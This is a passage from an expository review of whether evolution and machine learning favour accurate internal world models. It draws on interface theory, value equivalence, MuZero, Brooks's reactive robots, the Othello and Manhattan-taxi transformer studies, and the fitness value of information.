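| Levels 1–3, 4–8 and 9–11 from one another | 13.6 | 16.3 | 14.9 |

With two percepts, no division does better than separating 1–5 from 6–11, which preserves the order of dampness. The strategy that won on beetles alone now scores well below it. With a third percept, the forager can preserve the order and still earn the full 13.6 on beetles, so Hoffman's condition of equal complexity matters a good deal.

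The result reverses if logs can look different to the forager depending on what it wants. It could then separate 4–8 from the rest when hunting and 1–5 from 6–11 when nesting, and average 15.6. So the dispute depends on whether one fixed perceptual system has to serve many payoff functions. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is fixed in this sense. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. They acknowledge that the general claim is controversial and make their conclusion conditional on it.

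They tested the idea with a genetic algorithm. Each of 1,000 agents saw 11 amounts of a resource in two colours and made 100 choices per generation. The payoff functions varied from choice to choice, but an agent's colours stayed the same. About 99% of the random starting strategies were not veridical. After 1,500 generations, a veridical strategy was the most common in 8% of simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000.

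Selection can favour veridical strategies without thousands of tasks if the tasks differ enough. When two payoff functions overlapped by only about 10%, veridical strategies won every time, and at 50% overlap they won 91% of the time. Random payoff functions often resemble each other, which is probably why so many were needed. With two colours, though, "veridical" means only that the agent separates smaller amounts from larger ones at a single boundary. The experiment therefore shows selection for the right kind of distinction, but a very coarse one.

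Martínez reaches a similar conclusion from a model of insects that combine two senses. Some bark beetles choose a host tree by its smell and bark colour. In the model, payoff peaks at a weak smell on dark trees and at a strong smell on light ones. The best strategy is truthful. Its signals preserve the order of smell strengths, and the rest of the animal combines them with the colour. Its payoff is 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best interface strategy. The interface strategy does better only when the two peaks are within about one standard deviation of each other, because the two contexts are then nearly the same task.

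Even a single goal can be enough to favour accuracy when the agent acts on the resource instead of just choosing it. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, recounts Barton Anderson's argument about animals that regulate their own condition. An animal that perceives only "bad" can tell that its salt level is off, but not whether to look for salt or for water. Each corrective action has its own payoff function, so a single need creates several payoff functions. Angelucci, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argues that information that looks useless in a static environment raises fitness, up to a point, in a changing one, even against a competitor that uses the same number of bits.

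Dalla Riva turns the reply into a theorem. The agent has a fixed encoding of states into percepts and must estimate each state's payoff on whatever task it faces. The distance between two states $w_1$ and $w_2$ is their average squared difference in payoff $f$ over all tasks:

$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big].$$

An encoding allows perfect estimates if and only if it never merges two states whose distance is above zero. For the forager hunting beetles, levels 3 and 9 are at distance zero because both have a payoff of 10. When the lining task is as common as the beetle task, their distance is (0 + 25²)/2 = 312.5. The beetle task alone requires six percepts, one for each payoff, while the two tasks together require all eleven. Adding tasks never reduces the number of distinctions an agent needs, but distinctions that affect no task remain optional. When an agent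 has too few percepts for all the distinctions it needs, the best encoding keeps the ones that matter most on average.

Evolution may not respond to a positive distance. Dalla Riva simulated populations with eleven states and eleven percepts under six families of tasks. About 65% of the population came to distinguish every state in one family, and about 15% did in another. Almost none did in the remaining four, because the closest states differed too little in payoff for selection to overcome mutation.

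Dalla Riva's standard of truth also differs from that of Berke and colleagues. An encoding that gives each dampness level its own percept satisfies the theorem even if the order of the percepts is scrambled. Hoffman could accept such an encoding as an interface with many icons. Edelman, a cognitive scientist who replied to Hoffman and colleagues, accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but expects selection to favour truth about the relations between objects. Preserving the order of levels is a simple case, and it can help an agent judge a new task in which neighbouring levels have similar payoffs.

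### Value equivalence

Reinforcement learning researchers ask a parallel question about the transition function. Grimm's principle of value equivalence starts from the observation that an agent with limited capacity needs a model only for planning. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big],$$

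where $r$ is the reward, $p$ the transition function and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ be the same update with the model's reward and transition function in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

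Suppose a forager finds a tunnel that leads to chambers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When the forager is hungry, the chambers are worth 10, 4 and 0, so entering the tunnel is worth 6.2. A model with probabilities 0.62, 0 and 0.38 also gives 6.2. This model is false, since it rules out chamber B, but a hungry forager loses nothing by using it. Now suppose the forager is sometimes thirsty, and the chambers are then worth 0, 6 and 3. The true value of entering is 2.4, but the false model gives 1.14. Only the true probabilities give the right value for both hunger and thirst.

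For a known reward and a single action, each independent value function removes one dimension from the set of acceptable predictions. In an environment with $|S|$ states, at most $|S|-1$ such functions, not counting the constant function, are needed to leave only the true prediction. A function that combines earlier ones removes nothing, just as near-duplicate tasks did little for veridical perception. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how, in general, the set of acceptable models shrinks as policies and value functions are added, until only the true transition function remains. Letcher and colleagues give Grimm's condition for reaching that point, which requires enough value functions to form a basis for all functions on the states and as many sufficiently independent policies as there are actions.

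The choice of policies in $\Pi$ matters because an update averages over the actions that a policy takes. Suppose digging is worth 6, waiting is worth 2, and the only policy in $\Pi$ picks each with probability 1/2. A model that swaps the two values still gives the correct average of 4, so it evaluates this policy perfectly. But an agent that used the model to choose a better policy would always wait, even though digging is worth more.

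*VPFlow* (2026) applies the principle to agents with goals. It treats two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if the agent's value function rates them equally. With a single goal, the model can confuse positions that are equally distant from it, as in the maze of Letcher and colleagues. In an open field, these positions form a circle. A second goal leaves at most two of them, and a third, not in line with the first two, leaves one. A richer set of goals therefore pushes the model towards the true position, although none of the goals directly requires it.

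### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games, plans with a model that need not resemble the game. A network turns recent observations into an internal state. A learned transition function takes that state and a possible action and returns the next internal state and a predicted reward. The network also predicts a value and a policy from each internal state. According to *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021), a tree search uses these predictions to find a better policy, and training then updates the network using the results.

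The training loss for a sequence of actions has the form

$$\sum_k \big[\ell_{\text{reward}}(k) + \ell_{\text{value}}(k) + \ell_{\text{policy}}(k)\big],$$

where each term compares a prediction $k$ steps ahead with what the agent received or what its search recommended. No term compares the predicted internal state with the next screen or board. The transition function can therefore discard or distort anything that these three predictions don't need. MuZero's designers built in a place for a model, so the model is not an implicit one in the strict sense, but it shows what such a component learns when only task-related quantities guide it.

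*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested whether the learned model is useful beyond the agent's current behaviour. The experiment took models from different points in training and used each to predict the value of policies that the same agent followed at other points. Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own training step. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test there looked only five steps ahead instead of ten. We would expect this pattern from a model that is value equivalent for a narrow set of policies. It limits planning, because a planner must identify policies that are better than its current one.

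The loss itself can also favour a false model. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that MuZero-style losses, as normally used, don't always recover the correct model and value function. Suppose, for example, that a move leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. An accurate model that samples its predictions with these probabilities often samples the wrong outcome, so its average squared error is 0.32. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.8 has an error of only 0.16, because 0.8 is the correct average value, even though that state never occurs. Voelcker and colleagues also find that deterministic models can be enough for accurate values, although calibrated stochastic models still have advantages, and they propose corrections to the loss.

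### Where the two literatures agree and differ

According to both literatures, selection does not favour preserving a distinction that has no effect on payoff, and more distinctions affect payoff when tasks are sufficiently different. The theorem of Richens and colleagues on diverse goals covers the extreme case, in which goals are so varied that only models close to the true transition function are acceptable.

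Accounts of why selection favours useful models differ on whether accuracy is a handicap. The true model is always value equivalent, so under Grimm's principle an agent has reason to prefer a false model only if it is simpler or easier to learn. Freeman, Metz and Ha's usefully wrong models fit this more modest view. Hoffman's stronger claim, that truthful perception loses, depends on holding complexity equal. A forager that distinguished all eleven levels of dampness would earn 14.4 on beetles, as much as one with six percepts tuned to payoff. If the extra percepts don't reduce fitness, selection on that task favours neither forager.

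Truth also means different things in these literatures. Grimm takes the list of states as given and treats the transition function over that list as the truth. Interface theorists doubt that our own list of states corresponds to anything outside perception. The simulations can't settle whether it does, because Berke and colleagues, like Mark and colleagues before them, decide in advance what the real resources are. The simulations also don't bear directly on dynamics, because their agents choose among resources and collect a payoff. An agent could therefore evolve perfectly accurate perception without learning what its actions lead to.

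The reply to Hoffman assumes that an agent encodes its observations the same way for every goal, which is the reply's most uncertain step when applied to trained networks. A network that receives its goal together with its observations can encode the same observation differently for each goal, as the forager did when it saw logs one way for hunting and another for nesting. Training on many goals then creates pressure for a shared, accurate representation only to the extent that limited capacity or the network's design makes the network use the same representation across goals.

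## The case that reactive policies and stored responses are enough

A forager that sorts logs by payoff still represents something about them. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that many agents can manage with much less. He criticised robots that used their sensors to build a detailed description of a room, planned a path through the description, and then moved. The description took a long time to compute and went out of date as soon as someone moved a chair. Brooks proposed that the robot instead look at the room again whenever it needed information, so that the world served as its own model and was always up to date.

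### Layered control

Brooks built robots from layers that each connected sensors to motors and ran all the time. In an early robot, the lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, stronger for nearer obstacles, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. A second layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes, so the robot wandered without hitting anything. A third layer looked for a distant place and headed towards it. When the lowest layer steered around an obstacle, the third layer measured how far the robot had strayed and corrected its course. Each higher layer overrode some of the signals in the layers below it but left them otherwise unchanged, so the robot could still avoid walls if a higher layer failed.

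Herbert, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped turning, with no message from the layers that had steered it towards the can. The hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers. Because Herbert followed no stored plan, a person could hand it a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

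Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that sense and move well and only a few hundred million more to produce humans. He inferred that reacting to the world is the hard part of intelligence. The timing is only weak evidence about whether agents need models, because it doesn't show how the early animals controlled their behaviour.

Brooks rejected a central, all-purpose description of the environment that the robot must consult before it acts. He still allowed for more limited internal models, though critics often took him to be ruling them out altogether. A later history of the debate, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his answer that a robot can have "representations which are partial models of the world". Even his early robot had a third layer that stored a destination and tracked the robot's movements.

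### What the senses leave out

In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) replied that some problems are "representation-hungry". *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (Facchin, 2026) defines these as problems that concern absent or abstract targets. The hidden beetle is an absent target because neither log looks any different once the beetle is out of sight. Food is an abstract target if beetles, berries and roots have no colour, shape or smell in common, because the forager then can't identify food by any single sensory signal.

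Clark and Toribio concluded that the sceptics had claimed more than their evidence supported. But they also replaced the choice between representing and not representing with a continuum of degrees and types. This suits the forager, which may need to remember only the side of the last sighting, more than Brooks's simplest layers provide but far less than a map of the forest. The argument continues. Facchin says that earlier answers to the challenge failed to convince its supporters, and proposes another.

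### Routes through Manhattan

A large neural network can store far more responses than Brooks could program by hand. It might therefore perform well by using thousands of local rules, each reliable in a narrow range of situations, that never combine into a consistent account of the environment. Researchers can test this only if they know the environment's true states and the rules for moving between them. Here, "world model" means a network's representation of those states and rules.

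Good predictions alone are not enough evidence that a system models its environment. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. But if each column holds 1,000 discs, its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different boards may allow the same moves until many moves later, when a column fills up on one but not the other.

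Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whole sequences of moves. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "east", and the network learned to predict the next move. They trained one network on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes calculated after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

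In the *compression test*, the network receives two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. It passes if it accepts the same continuations after both. In the *distinction test*, the routes lead to different states, and some continuations are legal from the first state but not the second. The score below is the share of those continuations that the network accepts after the first route but not after the second.

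| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe identifies the intersection | Compression score | Distinction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. When the experimenters replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so replacing 1% of turns would put a detour in roughly a third of routes. A single detour was probably enough to ruin most routes. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

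The amount of training doesn't seem to explain this difference. The network trained on routes with traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had 31 million training routes, ten times as many as the shortest-route network, but it handled detours no better. Random walks include places that are not on any reasonable route to the destination, and detours put the network in such places.

The compression test is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the network failed if it rejected any turn in them after the other route. If each continuation had 40 turns, a network that made a random error on one turn in 1,700 would fail about half the time. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 could therefore come from rare errors. But Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by that network's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible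 directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone would not have produced the network's map.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes the conclusion that the network lacks a faithful map. It argues that a network may contain an accurate map but use unreliable mechanisms to find its position on the map and choose a route. A map reconstructed from the network's output cannot distinguish an inaccurate internal map from poor use of an accurate one. This is a fair objection to the claim about internal structure, but the network is still fragile. To produce an agent that can cope with detours, selection would have to improve both the map and how the agent uses it.

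*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the same data to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and the implied street map became more consistent with the real one. However, the resulting world model is not an implicit one, because the added objective trains the internal dynamics directly.

### Learning something new

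A network might contain a model but rely on it only for the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with an *inductive bias probe*. They fine-tuned a trained network on small sets of examples whose answers depended only on the true state, and observed how it generalised. If the network relies on the true state, it should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, and often different answers for histories that lead to different states.

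In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which under Newton's laws is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. They used a program to search for the formula that best described the transformer's answers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. With a comparison model that received the true state, the program found the correct law every time.

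*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows how much this result depends on the history the network is given. In a simplified version of the experiment, networks given many past positions learned to fit an ellipse to them, as Kepler did. Networks given only two learned a Newtonian model. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity and the sun's pull on it, but not to fit an ellipse reliably. The ellipse is a poor guide to forces, but it compactly describes the whole orbit and is not a collection of unrelated rules. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's laws and still have a coherent model of something else.

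Limited access to history may matter in simpler environments too. In the 2025 study, networks learned to follow an agent moving along a line of five positions. Every network's top prediction was always legal. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position consistently and 0.68 for distinguishing different positions. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A transformer can reread the entire history at each step, so it has less need to keep a running record of the current state, which could explain the difference, although the two designs also differ in other ways.

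### The dispute over Othello

The longest-running dispute concerns networks trained on the board game Othello. Each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many squares, and the list of moves doesn't directly give the colour of any disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When they removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, even though the network can't have memorised the games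 that were removed.

A small neural network used as a probe recovered the contents of each square with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26% when applied to a network with random weights. The researchers then edited the activations to change one square and compared the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edited predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited ones. The edits worked just as well for boards that can never occur in legal play.

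Linear probes did badly at first, with errors above 20%, which raised the suspicion that the more powerful probe was computing much of the board state itself rather than reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed that suspicion. The network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, not as black or white. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

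The network therefore has information about the board that affects its predictions. The "bag of heuristics" reading concerns how the network computes that information. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) describes a rule that applies when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule pushes the network towards labelling B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This is wrong if B4 or C4 already belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct it. Other neurons respond to the number of moves played, which helps because corners are rarely legal moves early in the game. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the network has many such rules and no single concise algorithm, though they could not exclude one.

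*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well simple rules describe the network's neurons. Short decision trees accounted for at least 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. When the researchers switched off neurons tied to one pattern of discs, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% for control patterns. The rules affect the output, but in most cases the network had other ways to reach the right answer.

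A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post objected that local rules and an algorithm can be the same thing. A program that uses a few nested loops to check for legal moves performs many local checks when it runs. If all the checks ran at once, as they largely must in a network with eight layers, an observer might see only unrelated rules. The objection is a good one, because finding local rules does not show that the network lacks a model unless those rules also give inconsistent results.

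Consistency depends heavily on the training games. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, and the taxi researchers later tested both networks.

| Measure | Random legal games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Lowest error of the board probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Compression score | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Valid games when random legal moves replace 10% of its moves | 97% | 5% |

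Random play covers many more kinds of position than expert play, but there were also over a hundred times as many random games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven types of language model on different amounts of data. With 20,000 games of each kind, most of the models made fewer illegal predictions on championship games than on random ones, so variety alone may not explain the table. With the full set of random games, all seven types had error rates below 0.1% when predicting a single move, but 2.8 to 6.2% when producing two moves at a time. All seven developed similar internal layouts of the board, which is stronger evidence that they represent the state of the game than that they use the rules reliably.

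Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. A probe fitted to one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as effectively as that game's own probe, so the network had not simply stored two separate sets of move statistics. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability a network gave to illegal moves, which was low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58.

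The inductive bias probe gave a less favourable result. A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one, and did worse at distinguishing different boards. Networks fine-tuned to output the board often produced boards that contained errors but still implied the correct set of legal moves. The networks tended to group boards by the moves they allow, much as a model trained for value merges states of equal value. Training on legal moves can produce an accurate board representation that has little influence on how the network learns its next task.

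### From prediction to reward

All these networks learned to predict sequences rather than to maximize reward. Sequence prediction provides a target at every step, whereas reward may arrive only at the end. If a network with such detailed feedback can score well without a coherent model, an agent with less feedback presumably can too.

But an agent trained on reward produces its own experience. If it explores, it takes wrong turns and is rewarded for recovering from them, so its training resembles the random walks more than the shortest routes. As it improves and explores less, its experience narrows again. The taxi results therefore suggest that how widely an agent explores affects how coherent its model becomes, but the percentages do not apply to agents trained on reward.

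Unlike Brooks's robots, the taxi networks received no observations of the streets. They had to work out their position from the turns already taken, so they could not use the world itself as their model. An agent with a camera and a compass could recover from many detours by taking an open street that leads roughly towards its destination. The networks' fragility is evidence that stored responses can fail in unfamiliar situations, but not that reactive control would fail in the same city.

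### When local rules are enough

The case against models is strongest when situations recur, the agent can sense what matters, and training resembles use. Under those conditions, the shortest-route network was almost perfect, and a recurrent network with random weights can be enough to drive a simulated car well. Agents whose goals concern only the next state do not need to know the transition probabilities. The case weakens when there are many more possible situations, as in the burrow with 20 tunnels, or when the agent can no longer observe the relevant facts.

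The view that reactive policies and stored responses are enough would be weakened if an agent succeeded on new combinations of conditions that local rules get wrong. Suppose a forager learns in a burrow where at most one tunnel is ever blocked. It might learn to take the east tunnel when the north one is blocked, and the north tunnel when the east one is blocked. If both are blocked for the first time, these rules send it back and forth between them, while a forager with a map can take the longer route through the south. The experimenter has to specify the local rules before the test, because otherwise a sceptic can explain any success by adding another rule.

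The Othello experiments come close to such a test but fall short. A position reached from an opening left out of training is new as a whole, but most of its small patterns also occur in other games, so rules about those patterns could still handle it. A better test would leave out of training every position where a known rule, such as the one for A4, gives the wrong answer. If the network still predicted the right moves there, local rules would be a much less plausible explanation. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a network can represent the board accurately and still predict the wrong moves.

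## Which conditions make an internal model worth its cost

A forager can get by with local rules in a burrow where only one tunnel closes at a time, but it does better with a map if several close at the same time. The map takes memory to store and time to consult, so selection favours it only if it improves the forager's results enough to outweigh these demands. Much of the disagreement about world models is about how often environments meet this condition. Here a model can hold information about the current state, the dynamics or both, since either kind takes resources to store and use.

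### What information is worth to a lineage

Biologists can calculate this value with the mathematics behind the Kelly criterion. *The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) replaces the gambler's wealth with a lineage of organisms and defines the fitness value of a cue as the largest reduction in fitness that selection would favour in exchange for the ability to detect and respond to it.

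Suppose each year is wet or dry with equal probability, and each young forager develops into a wet type or a dry type before the weather arrives. Only the matching type survives, and every survivor leaves four offspring. A lineage that produces only one type dies out the first year the weather doesn't match. The best strategy for a lineage is to produce both types equally. Half its members then survive each year, and it grows by a factor of 4 × 0.5 = 2.

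If a cue in spring always reveals the coming weather, every forager can develop into the right type and the lineage grows by a factor of 4. A perfect cue therefore doubles its growth factor. Now suppose all the foragers see the same cue and it is right 90% of the time. The best response is for 90% of them to follow it and 10% to do the opposite. The lineage grows by 3.6 in years when the cue is right and by 0.4 in years when it is wrong, which gives a long-run average of

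$$3.6^{0.9} \times 0.4^{0.1} \approx 2.89,$$

or about 1.44 times the growth without a cue.

This gain equals the *mutual information* between the cue and the environment, the amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty. Without the cue, the uncertainty about the weather is 1 bit. With it, 0.47 bits remain, so the cue supplies 0.53 bits, and $2^{0.53}$ is about 1.44. In general, the growth rate in bits per generation is

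$$g = \sum_e p(e)\log_2 d_e - H(E \mid C) - D(p \,\|\, x),$$

where $p(e)$ is the probability of environment $e$, $d_e$ is the number of offspring that the matching type leaves there, and $H(E \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the cue. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the lineage's bets $x$ are from the probabilities that the cue supports.

The last term makes precise the claim that performance falls as beliefs move further from the truth. A lineage that treats the 90% cue as if it were right 80% of the time loses 0.05 bits a year and grows by a factor of 2.79 instead of 2.89. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) therefore describes a well-adapted population as having evolved an internal model of its environment's statistics. This is a weak kind of model, because a developmental switch that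 follows the cue nine times out of ten would be enough, and no individual forager would have to represent the probability.

If the equipment for detecting a cue uses resources that would otherwise go to offspring, detecting the 90% cue is worthwhile only when the equipment takes up to 31% of them. A lineage that uses 25% grows by a factor of 2.17 and outgrows its rivals. At 35%, the factor is only 1.88, and lineages that ignore the cue replace it.

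| Accuracy of the shared cue | Value in bits | Growth multiplied by | Largest share of offspring worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 70% | 0.12 | 1.09 | 8% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.21 | 18% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.44 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.92 | 1.89 | 47% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |

Raising a sensor's accuracy from 50% to 60% is worth 0.03 bits, while raising it from 90% to 100% is worth 0.47. A lineage gets diminishing returns from fitting its bets more closely to the evidence it has, but increasing returns from better evidence. How far selection should improve a sensor depends on how quickly the growth given up for accuracy rises. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) includes this trade-off among its exercises. At 90% accuracy, one more percentage point is worth about 2% more growth, so selection stops there if the lineage would have to give up more growth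 than that to get it.

### Where information and growth come apart

The equality between information and growth depends on strong assumptions, including that only the matching type survives. In another example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the matching type leaves five offspring in one environment and three in the other, and the wrong type always leaves one. If the environments are equally common, a perfect cue adds 0.65 bits to the growth rate, although it removes a full bit of uncertainty. If the first environment occurs 90% of the time, organisms without a cue should all develop into the type that matches it. A perfect cue then adds only 0.16 bits to the growth rate, although it removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

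Mutual information is still an upper limit on a cue's value in these cases, and even a weak cue can reach it. If two environments are equally common, a cue that is right 70% of the time is worth the full 0.12 bits, because the lineage does best by producing a mixture of types whatever the cue indicates.

The upper limit does not hold when organisms sense the environment separately. If each forager follows its own reading of the weather, and each reading has an independent 90% chance of being right, then 90% survive every year and the lineage grows by a factor of 3.6. That is 1.8 times the growth without a cue, a gain of 0.85 bits, although each reading carries only 0.53 bits of information. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) shows that individually sensed signals are always worth more on average than their mutual information, because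 selection keeps the organisms that happened to receive better signals. These foragers also do best if they treat a 90% reading as certain. Selection therefore need not favour individuals whose responses match the probabilities, even when it strongly favours having the sensor.

Rivoire and Leibler's remaining assumption is that organisms inherit no information about past conditions. If they do inherit such information, a cue is valuable only for the information it adds to what they inherited.

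The figures in bits also don't carry over directly to trained networks, because a policy gradient maximises average return, while a lineage in a shared, changing environment is selected for the long-run product of its growth factors. An agent that gets a reward of 4 for each correct guess about the weather should always follow the 90% cue, for an average reward of 3.6 per guess, since a wrong guess loses it one reward and doesn't end its lineage.

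Evolution selects against useless models more strongly than gradient descent does. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* explains that free information never lowers the reproductive value an organism can achieve, but that real organisms spend resources on information, so ignorance can be better. Gradient descent usually doesn't penalize a network for computation. A network of fixed size runs the same calculations whether or not some of them model the environment, so a model mainly takes up capacity and training that could have gone to something else.

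### Complex environments and crude sensors

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1996 that the function of cognition is to help organisms deal with environmental complexity. According to a review in Times Higher Education, this *environmental complexity thesis* does not depend on any particular theory of how cognition works. It therefore supports selection for flexible behaviour more directly than selection for models. In *Complexity revisited* (2017), Godfrey-Smith still sees value in the thesis, but calls it a mistake to have placed it on one side of a wider dispute between explanations based on factors outside an organism and explanations based on factors inside it.

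Bacteria provide some supporting evidence. Lyon's *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* reports that microbiologists use the number of signalling proteins in a bacterium's genome to gauge how complex its surroundings are. But it also warns that the number is not always a reliable guide to complex behaviour. A signalling protein may only connect one stimulus to one response.

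The thesis also doesn't explain how cognition began, since the first sensors were presumably poor and poor sensors are of little use. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) addresses this problem with a model of prey that can either flee all the time or give up some fitness to have a sensor and flee only when they detect a predator.

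Suppose that missing every hawk would cost a forager 1 unit of fitness on average, and that fleeing whenever there is no hawk would cost 0.5. A forager with faint hearing flees when a sound passes some threshold. Compare two thresholds for the same sensor:

| | Balanced threshold | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks missed | 31% | 12% |
| Needless fleeing when there is no hawk | 31% | 58% |
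| Saved by not fleeing needlessly | 0.346 | 0.210 |
| Lost to missed hawks | 0.309 | 0.115 |
| Net gain over always fleeing | 0.037 | 0.095 |

If the sensor lowers fitness by 0.05, the balanced forager does worse than one that always flees and needs no sensor. The cautious forager does better, even though it flees needlessly most of the time. A crude sensor can therefore spread if the organism's response to it avoids the more harmful mistake.

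Turner and colleagues measure complexity by how close the two mistakes are in the total harm they cause. When the harms are nearly equal, many combinations of sensor and threshold are worthwhile, but when one mistake is far worse, few do better than a fixed precaution. Yet deadlier predators also make a good sensor more valuable to animals that already have one. In the model, the same change in the environment leads some populations to improve their sensors and others to lose them, depending on how good the sensors were before. Sensors can use a lot of energy. A blowfly's retina uses 8% of the fly's energy, and animals in dark caves often lose their sight.

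### Missing observations

A cue gives an organism information about the present state, but an agent that sees its environment only occasionally may also need to know how the state changes. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) studied this with an agent that saw the real environment with a fixed probability at each step. Otherwise, it received an observation generated by a second network from the previous observation and action. The policy could not distinguish real observations from generated ones.

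The researchers trained the policy and the second network together on reward alone, using a population-based method related to evolution strategies. The training never compared an invented observation with the real one.

In the main task, a cart on a track has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. Agents that saw 10% of the frames solved it, and agents that saw 5% solved it about half the time. To test what the second network had learned, the researchers trained a new policy using only that network as a simulator, then ran the policy on the real task. Some of the networks trained with about 3 to 5% of real frames produced policies that could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. When agents saw the environment often, they did not need the second network's predictions, and that network never became a usable model.

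The models that did emerge had errors that mattered little for the task. In one, the pole came to rest at a tilt. Balancing a pole that is already upright requires only occasional observations, so the network learned mainly the harder part, swinging the pole up. Policies trained in these models could outperform those trained in a network of the same size that had learned explicitly to predict the next observation, but this advantage disappeared when the explicit predictor was ten times as wide.

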